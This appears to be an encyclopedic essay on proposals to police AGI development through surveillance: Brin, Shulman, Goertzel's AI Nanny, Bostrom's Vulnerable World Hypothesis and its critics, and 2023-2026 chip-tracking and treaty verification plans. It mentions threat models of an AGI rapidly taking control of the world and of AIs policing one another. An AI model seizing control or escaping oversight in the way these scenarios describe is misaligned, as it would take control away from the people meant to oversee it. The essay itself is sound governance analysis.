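# Worldwide surveillance of computing and research to stop unsafe AGI projects

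## Brin's transparent society and the first proposals to police AGI, 1998 to 2017

Worldwide surveillance of computing and research is one proposed answer to the worry that a single artificial intelligence (AI) project, in any country, could build a catastrophic system before anyone outside the project knew of it. The feared system is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, or superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Proponents argue that if one project is enough to do the damage, somebody must be able to see and stop every such project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for surveillance on that scale in 2019, but the idea is older, and several of the people who first described parts of it were not arguing for it.

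Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give two reasons why a single project could matter so much. An AGI may be expensive to develop, but anyone who has the software can copy it cheaply. It could also gain power fast, and in what they call a hard takeoff it gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. They therefore argue that a proposal needs some way to make nearly all AGIs safe, or to keep the rest from doing considerable harm. A superintelligence that obeys its owners perfectly could also be a problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how the first country to own one might gain enough military and economic strength to limit or eliminate its rivals' AI programs. Both scenarios depend on one project gaining its lead quickly. A missed project would matter much less in the soft takeoff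 that Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe, which is slow enough for people to keep correcting mistakes.

An authority looking for an unsafe AGI project could watch people (whom they talk to, what they buy), computers, or research itself. Watching computers means tracking compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. The authority could do this through mass surveillance, which is continuous observation of whole populations, whether or not anyone is suspected. It could also use verification, a narrower set of checks by which the parties to an agreement confirm that the others are keeping it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, from August 2026, lists what a verifier has to settle: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspectors learn in the process, and whether they would detect a breach in time. A camera on a lamp post settles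 none of these questions, since it records everybody and someone decides afterwards what to look for. But verification needs an agreement to verify, and it cannot make governments want restraint if they don't already. The early proposals often failed to distinguish mass surveillance from verification.

### Who may look

The science-fiction writer David Brin published *The Transparent Society* in May 1998. It is about accountability and, in the words of Brin's transparency page, "threats to privacy and openness in the information age." The book was not about policing AGI, but it raises the question of who will watch the people doing the watching, which every later scheme has to address.

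In his opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two cities ten or twenty years ahead. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and rooftop, and street crime has nearly vanished in both. In the first city, the pictures go to police headquarters, where officers scan them for offenses against public order, or perhaps against approved opinion. In the second, any citizen can view any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out walking checks that nobody is lurking around the next corner. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that strangers may be watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places but not from police headquarters, and citizens can also watch the camera control room.

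Brin thought surveillance cameras would spread whatever anyone decided. He cited the English town of King's Lynn, where police had installed sixty cameras and where, he reported, crime in or near the covered zones fell to one seventieth of its former level. Britain as a whole already had more than 300,000. He argued that laws against cameras would only drive them out of sight, while people might go on believing that the authorities had dismantled them. The remaining choice was who should have access, and Brin wanted to open it to everyone. He argued that criticism is the only known cure for error, and that a society has to force it on its leaders because they hate to hear it. He therefore proposed reciprocal transparency, under which whoever can watch the public must be equally open to being watched by it. He left many questions open, including whether convicted felons should have access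 and whether anyone at all should be allowed to use software to pick one face out of a crowd.

Brin's crime figures concern acts that people commit in the street. People write AI software indoors, on a screen, and homes are off limits in his second city. Taken literally, surveillance in his open city would not detect a project in a spare bedroom. Detecting it would require surveillance inside homes, which Brin wanted to protect.

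The security technologist Bruce Schneier attacked the principle of mutual transparency in his March 2008 essay *Privacy and Power*. He argued that equal visibility does not produce equality when the two sides start with unequal power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a secret watch list, but you can do nothing comparable with the officer's name. Schneier compared existing power to an exponent in an equation for the value of new information, so the powerful gain more than the weak from the same disclosure. He concluded that forcing openness on government is generally good because it narrows the gap in power, and that forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad because it widens the gap.

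In *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin answered that the exponent applies at least as strongly to secrets, because the powerful also gain more from hiding things. He argued that free societies had dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another (regulators against moguls, unions against management) and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organizations. His example for privacy was a restaurant, where diners leave each other alone because a snoop is easy to catch, and where paper screens between the tables would mostly help the snoop. He also expected that, under Schneier's one-way rule, elites would get to decide which people count as a dangerous elite.

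Schneier and Brin both approve of sousveillance, the observation of authorities by ordinary people. Schneier's essay gives the example of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors later indicted the detective for perjury because he had denied under oath that any questioning took place. The two writers disagree about authorities watching the public. Nearly all the surveillance in a scheme to find hidden AI research would be of this kind, since inspectors would be examining private people's machines and messages. Brin does not say in his reply what citizens would see of an intelligence agency in return, or what they could do with that information. Until somebody specifies this, Schneier has the better argument about this use of surveillance.

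Brin eventually applied his principle to AI. In a 2023 WIRED essay, summarized in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), he proposed that the most powerful AIs should be distinct individuals, rewarded with things like memory and processor space for exposing one another's faults. In January 2026 he was still recommending AIs that hold each other accountable.

### Machines as inspectors

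Brin's transparent society relied on people to do the watching. By about 2010, a small group of writers on AGI was considering whether software could do it instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected these writers' suggestions under the heading "International mass surveillance" in a survey for general scientific readers. They began by observing that regulating AGI only works if it is global, which requires persuading many countries to adopt rules and enforcing them within each country.

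Carl Shulman wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) for the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He examined the common view that AI regulation must fail because of competition between jurisdictions, as efforts against nuclear proliferation had, and looked for ways software differs from the nuclear case. One difference, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report it, is that AI could help with the policing. Narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) and early AGIs could search data from wiretaps and mass surveillance for signs that someone was building a more advanced AGI.

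His second idea was a treaty inspector that cannot spy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked it out for emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Suppose two states distrust each other, and each has emulations whose loyalties it has tested thoroughly. They form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. An open-source program shields the team from tampering, and every member can examine the sensor data and has an independent way to alert the world to a violation. The team's messages must be public, and short enough to leave no room for hidden codes. The operators periodically restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they saw. A government could then admit the team to its most secret sites without fearing that a rival would learn anything except that a breach had occurred.

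This is a clever answer to an old problem, which is that states refuse inspections largely because they fear what else the inspectors will find. The proposal is a form of verification, but its reach is closer to that of mass surveillance, since Shulman has the teams observing and testing "every member of the global citizenry". He acknowledged that a government with one loyal copy for every resident could enforce a liberal constitution or create a totalitarian state that never ends. Such inspectors also require technology about as advanced as what they are supposed to prevent, so they could guard against a second dangerous project more easily than against the first.

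The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that consequence and proposed first building an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI with the explicit goal of keeping the planet under control while humanity worked out how to bring about a good Singularity (the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow). In the abstract of his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he gave it mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and allowed that the delay might be permanent. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, lists a global surveillance network among the Nanny's components. The Nanny would also hand control to another AI at a set time. Goertzel thought such a system was probably feasible but conceded that it carried its own risks.

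But everyone would have to trust the Nanny. *Nanny AI* includes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that making a Nanny safe means solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any friendly AGI safe, so building one first would buy little time. A later paper, *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to avoid this problem by running the surveillance state on narrow AI, which is easier to control. But its first step is for the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, so people would have to trust the AI's owners instead of the AI.

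According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the philosopher Mark Walker held that a surveillance system must respect privacy to work, because one that violates it too much will meet widespread sabotage. He suggested that the system automatically remove pictures of people before sending its data on, but leave in pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could make this work. Researchers had repeatedly recovered identities from supposedly anonymous data, and Arvind Narayanan, who studied the problem, had said that any aspect of a personality can serve to identify someone. Walker's filter would also be harder to design for AGI than for bombs, which can be recognized by sight. Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt observed that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed, so it is hard to say what the filter should keep.

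Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Brin in their survey at this point, along with the inventor Steve Mann, who coined the word sousveillance and wanted private individuals to record the authorities in defense of civil liberties. They do not present either man as a supporter of policing AGI. They noted that a far-reaching surveillance network was unlikely to be politically acceptable for the sake of AGI alone, but that databases and cameras were spreading anyway. They tentatively suggested that if surveillance or sousveillance became commonplace for other reasons, it might be possible to use it against AGI risk as well. They did not address the fact that Brin and Mann wanted the cameras to restrain the authorities, who would be running the search for unsafe AGI projects.

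### Whether a project could stay hidden

How much surveillance the world would need depends on how easily someone could build AGI in secret, and early writers disagreed about this. The legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller both thought it would be easy, at least compared with nuclear weapons, which require a large infrastructure. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, doubted that a state could stop even its own residents from doing the research. He expected limits between states to work even less well, because AI brings military advantage and any limits would end up empowering "the worst nations on earth". He also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was overblown, and wanted the United States to fund research into friendly AI instead of regulating.

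Sotala and Yampolskiy noted, however, that cutting-edge research in high technology tends to need major investment, which fairly modest surveillance might detect. They did not settle the matter, which was difficult because estimates of the human brain's computing capacity differed by a factor of a thousand. Bostrom had put it at around 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10<sup>14</sup>. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer in the world managed about 10<sup>16</sup> and the five-hundredth fastest about 10<sup>13</sup>. The units are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the estimates is large enough to matter. On Moravec's figure, the top machine already had a hundred times the capacity of a brain, and a great many institutions owned or could rent a machine with at least a tenth of a brain's capacity. On Bostrom's figure, even the top machine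 was insufficient. Both estimates are for running a mind, and are little guide to how much compute a team would use in finding out how to build one.

If the large figure is nearer the truth, monitoring should focus on the computers. The writer Gwern Branwen had already remarked that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive, centralized factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. Sotala and Yampolskiy classed this idea among proposals to relinquish technology altogether, which they did not consider viable. It seems more plausible now, since the plans of 2023 to 2026 to track chips start from much the same fact.

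Secrecy also affects whether states would agree to a treaty. One holdout might be enough to cause the catastrophe, and nuclear disarmament and climate policy gave little reason to expect unanimity. Miller thought most governments would sign a treaty and then break it if cheating were easy to hide. He also imagined a country that was losing the race to AGI launching a nuclear first strike. Shulman thought instead that such a destabilizing technology might push leaders to cooperate more than usual, though neither he nor Miller had a precedent to rely on. Goertzel and Pitt added that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik" made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and that the remaining steps to human-level AGI could then take less time than negotiating the treaty.

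A less discussed weakness of domestic enforcement is that developers who think the danger is exaggerated will follow only the letter of a rule, so a scheme has to persuade many engineers as well as their governments.

Sotala and Yampolskiy ultimately favored regulation in general terms. They pointed out that the world had successfully regulated many technologies, and said that an AGI arms race was among the worst outcomes they could think of. They left open which form of regulation would work best and did not specifically endorse mass surveillance.

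### Many watchers instead of one

Two years later, a paper from the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, treated the central watcher itself as a danger. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, and Duettmann, compared three styles of monitoring. They argued that traditional top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and that Brin's mixture of surveillance and sousveillance could hold abuses in check but would destroy privacy. They preferred a decentralized network of automatic agents that would reveal nothing to any human unless someone's actions met criteria everybody had agreed on beforehand.

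They knew of one early experiment. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, had started a program called Thinthread that encrypted data about individuals and unlocked it only if a judge found probable cause. The program ended shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it. The episode suggests that such a design is technically possible, but it also shows how easily an agency can keep collecting data and drop the safeguards.

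Peterson and colleagues proposed this network for biological and nanotechnological weapons, which would require monitoring laboratories with only a handful of staff. They acknowledged that it might fail, noting that the illegal drug trade moves enormous sums every year despite existing surveillance. For AGI, they argued instead that if people can constrain the first AGI at all, they should use that ability to spread many AGIs among many owners, with checks and balances between them, rather than perfect a single one to rule well. They drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Goertzel's Nanny is a fair example of the single ruling AGI they wanted to avoid.

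It is uncertain whether many AGIs would restrain one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already considered having AGIs police each other, and concluded that this guards against one machine going wrong but fails if most of them share the same flaw. The plan also needs computers that an AGI cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues admitted that industry had shown little interest in building them, though most of the necessary techniques dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

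Their defense against nanotechnology would still concentrate power, though in a system instead of a government. Once deployed, the network of watchers would act physically against violators and hold what they call an effective monopoly of force. They wanted all parties to design the network openly and switch it on at the same time, so that nobody had to trust any single institution. But whoever finished early would be tempted to strike first, and they saw "no simple answer" to that problem.

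## Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance and the replies, from 2019

The earlier proposals were about who should police AGI. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in November 2019, is about invention in general, and AI appears mostly as a tool of surveillance. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thought people had avoided drawing one so far by luck, since their technology policy had not been especially careful.

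The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which requires detecting preparations for a prohibited act in time to stop it. They cannot reliably prevent a small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance and cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have diverse motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization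 even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP (the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year) that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less. He chose a threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

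### Easy nukes and other black balls

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In Bostrom's example, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep this secret, because he would have to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, and each explanation would spread the knowledge. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. If it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists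 and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and that surviving communities would live with paid informants and frequent police raids on homes.

If millions of people can each destroy a city, a few hundred probably will, even without conspiring. A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if a single use does more damage. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people can make a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that kills billions in a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

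He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability and distinguishes it from three others, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country, and global governance to bring in countries that refuse |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
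| 2b | A great many actors gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance, with closer surveillance only where the acts are hard to observe or need stopping at once |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-coordinated people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever uses the technology first |

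Where AI falls in Bostrom's typology depends on how hard AGI is to build. In a footnote, he puts the race to superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. Domestic surveillance would not solve this, because a government that can see every laboratory on its territory may still want its own laboratory to win. The racing states need an agreement, and Bostrom thinks stronger policing at home could just as easily worsen conflict between states as help them verify a treaty.

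AGI that was cheap to build would be closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. If anyone with ordinary equipment could build a catastrophic system, an agreement among governments would fail unless each government could also monitor its own residents. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability depends on people who want destruction, whereas someone could build an unsafe AGI while believing it safe. There would be more people like this than people who want destruction, and investigators could not identify them by their motives.

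Under Type 1, even one country that refuses surveillance could endanger the rest. Bostrom considers a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy. He argues that if one person there could start a pandemic that kills billions, the state would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, and other countries would have grounds for complaint. On this argument, a country could not opt out, however well it governed itself in other respects.

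### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. The name comes from an eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station receives the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces until an investigation needs them. Other software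 and human supervisors monitor the officers.

In one variant, 100 random citizens view an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to investigate. The public takes part in the surveillance, but this falls short of Brin's reciprocal transparency because the citizens watch one another, not the authorities.

The tag would record what people do in private rooms, which Brin's open city leaves unmonitored. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. Recognizing a dangerous AI project would be harder. For black balls in general, he asks whether watchers could distinguish dangerous preparations from behavior nobody wants to prohibit. A person training an unsafe AI system looks much like anyone else at a computer, and the training can continue for weeks with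 nobody in the room.

Bostrom does not estimate the system's cost, but he says that if it fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, that comes to about $1.08 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, the latest World Bank figure for world GDP when the paper appeared was about $86 trillion (World Economic Forum, 2019), and the figure for 2019 itself was $87.6 trillion (World Bank data on IndexMundi's *World* page). The system would therefore cost 1.2 or 1.3 percent of world GDP, and the price would have to fall to about $114 per person to reach 1 percent. The claim holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP in 2019 was $133 trillion on that measure (World Bank, *The size of the world economy in 2019*), so the share would be 0.8 percent.

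Market exchange rates seem better for pricing cameras and computing, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity seems better for the officers' wages. The global average also understates the burden on poor countries. The World Bank found five economies in sub-Saharan Africa where consumption per person was below $950 in 2019, and a cost of $140 per person is more than a seventh of that. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but he gives no figures for the saving.

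False alarms may be a bigger problem than money. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that one person in a million is dangerous, and that the software catches all of them but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. Among 7.7 billion people it finds 7,700 dangerous ones and flags about 7.7 million innocent ones. The number of innocents per real case is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the share of people who are dangerous:

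(1/1,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 1,000

Bostrom imagines that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Reaching that ratio would require cutting the error rate to one in 10,000, and the authorities would still jail 770,000 innocent people. He also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which gives almost the same ratio for people just over that threshold.

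Officers would review the alarms before anyone was jailed, which should help. But the tags run continuously, and if the false alarm rate of one in 1,000 applies to each day, officers would face 7.7 million false alarms daily. Even if the software overlooked only one dangerous person in 1,000, about eight would go undetected. They could destroy eight cities with easily made nuclear weapons, or end civilization with an easily made pathogen.

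### Building the system in advance

Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appeared might leave too little time to respond. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder, leaving the authorities days or even hours to act. A surveillance system would take many years to build, and agreement between states can take even longer. He notes that countries acted successfully on ozone depletion, but decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though all sides accepted the danger. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

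He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" because it would give a later government a ready-made means of imposing totalitarian rule. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that the police activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there if worse people came to power.

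Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In *The future of surveillance*, a 2018 talk, Garfinkel described the two failures that such a design must avoid: surveillance that violates privacy without enough accountability, and surveillance too weak to prevent a serious threat. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and is somewhat resistant to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. The fate of the Thinthread program is a reason for doubt, because a government can replace the whole system even if cryptography prevents any one official from looking alone.

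He adds that a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a hasty one that a government would otherwise launch in a crisis. This is possible, but only if the crisis would have come anyway.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict, and he says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He had made the same distinction in April 2019, some months before the journal version, when Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported on one of his talks. In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, he explains that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and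 instead describes what a general capacity to survive black balls would require. Readers have often taken him for an advocate, partly because the paper opens with a summary of policy implications that mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and leaves most of the reservations for later.

The capacity Bostrom has in mind would also be limited to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. AGI research doesn't meet that condition, since companies pursue it openly and legally. His argument would clearly apply only if a government banned the research and won very wide support for the ban.

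### Whether the world must watch everyone

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, examined the premises and the costs, and concluded that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. She argued that few people want a global catastrophe and that fewer still also have the means to cause one. Some terrorists use violence for a purpose and might negotiate. Cults that want the world to end will not negotiate, but they are small and probably less competent. Governments could also restrict materials, keep some research unpublished, or screen people with access to it.

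Bostrom already answers much of this in his text. He notes that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He argues that restricting materials works only if they are scarce, and that censorship works only until someone rediscovers the idea. He considers partial measures in biology, such as background checks and better tracking of equipment, a sensible start, but warns that they will not cover every case. So the disagreement is largely about whether a technology as accessible as easy nukes will ever appear. If mass destruction always requires a rare ingredient, authorities can monitor that ingredient without monitoring most people.

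In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković faults Bostrom for treating discovery as essentially random. He proposes that researchers map which technologies are possible and which depend on which, as in the "tech tree" of a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone develops them. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without a full description of every part. As a possible method, he cites work in the aerospace industry that ranks technologies by several conflicting criteria.

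This criticism is a little unfair. Bostrom allows that some technologies may show hints of their danger before they are developed, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He doubts that this is enough where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. A good map of easy ways to destroy civilization would also help anyone who wanted to do it. Bostrom makes the general point that risk assessment can add to a risk by spreading dangerous information.

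Ćirković also wants to reduce the number of people who wish for destruction. He suggests that totalitarianism produces many of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to find. His evidence is the novel and some scholarship on totalitarian ideology, so it is hard to know how large the effect would be.

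Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many people in this group it would take to cause devastation with a future technology, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the group changes its size by only 0.3 of a power of ten (log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.3). That changes the outcome in about 10 percent of cases if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and in 5 percent if it spans six. The same arithmetic weakens Ćirković's warning about surveillance, because doubling the group would add just as little to the risk. Deradicalization also would not stop a developer who builds an unsafe AGI with good intentions.

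### The government as the greater danger

Other critics accept that black balls may exist but deny that a world government with total surveillance would make anyone safer. They argue that governments have killed their own people on an enormous scale, and that this one would have no rival to restrain it and its victims would have nowhere to flee. To stay in power, it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including some that could protect people from a black ball. It would also have reason to develop dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's scheme has AI software watching nearly everyone on Earth, and he allows that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons. Governments also don't always use their power to solve problems. Many states could end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, but keep paying them because the recipients are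 well organized.

Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that if a bad ideology or an interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". In a note, he considers regimes that kill much of their own population once robots have replaced the workers and an AI police force can suppress any revolt, which he classes as a special case of Type 2a. He suggests that such secure and rich rulers would often have less reason to kill. He also argues that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection from Type-1 threats. Neither he nor the critics estimate the probability of either danger, though the critics can cite massacres that governments have committed, while easy nukes remain hypothetical.

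Some of these critics would rather speed up technology, hoping that a defense will emerge against each black ball, as cheap vaccines might protect against an engineered virus. This seems too optimistic as a general rule. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so disaster could still follow even if both were invented in the same year.

Brewer expects surveillance to discourage free thought and eccentricity even in the most favorable case, an effective, global system that well-meaning authorities run with democratic consent. She then drops these assumptions one at a time. A system that misses threats creates a false sense of security, one that leaves out some countries gives plotters somewhere to work, and officials who can watch for catastrophes will be tempted to watch for protests as well.

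The harm could also last a long time. In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney discuss same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were once illegal and which many people considered immoral. Opinion changed because a counterculture could experiment and show that morality could change, and the law changed later. They argue that surveillance that discouraged such experiments would make this kind of progress impossible. They add that AI now automates work that used to require human analysts, which removes a practical limit on watching everyone.

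Bostrom also worries that people who feel watched would become "blandly conventional", though he expects some benefits, such as milder punishments and more trust between strangers. His restriction to acts that nearly everyone condemns would in principle leave room for a counterculture. However, someone would have to enforce that restriction against the people who run the system, and a later government could prohibit more acts and use the existing cameras to police them.

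## Monitoring chips and data centers, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom's "freedom tag" could film a researcher at a keyboard, but the footage would show little of what a distant computer was doing. From 2023, several writers proposed monitoring the computers instead. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of its draft treaty. An authority could therefore track the chips without surveilling the general public.

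In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how inspectors might check a training run after it ended. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions, and inspectors would confirm that retraining from this record would very probably produce the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. He declined to extend the system to personal computers, calling this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds."

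### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, because the team thinks nobody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work.

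The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It bans any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Developers may not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to retrain a model that predates the treaty. These thresholds are strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already taken about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and MIRI counts about 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limits low partly because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute each year.

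A second limit, on hardware, would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university laboratory might.

Governments would first find existing chips. Owners would have to declare every group of chips above the limit, and officials would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. They would also interview the technicians who build data centers, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Owners would keep their chips, but someone with only a few hundred would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were. Chips that were never sold legally would be harder to account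 for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

New chips should be easier to track. Inspectors would follow them from fabrication to installation, and a factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them. Members could easily buy chips from each other, but outsiders generally could not. The supply is less concentrated than the list of Western and Taiwanese companies suggests. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that China's Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. That is still too much to ignore, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories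 as well.

At the declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, the running of existing models, which would remain legal. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and readings of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the declarations. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could confine a site to inference. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Before a training run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

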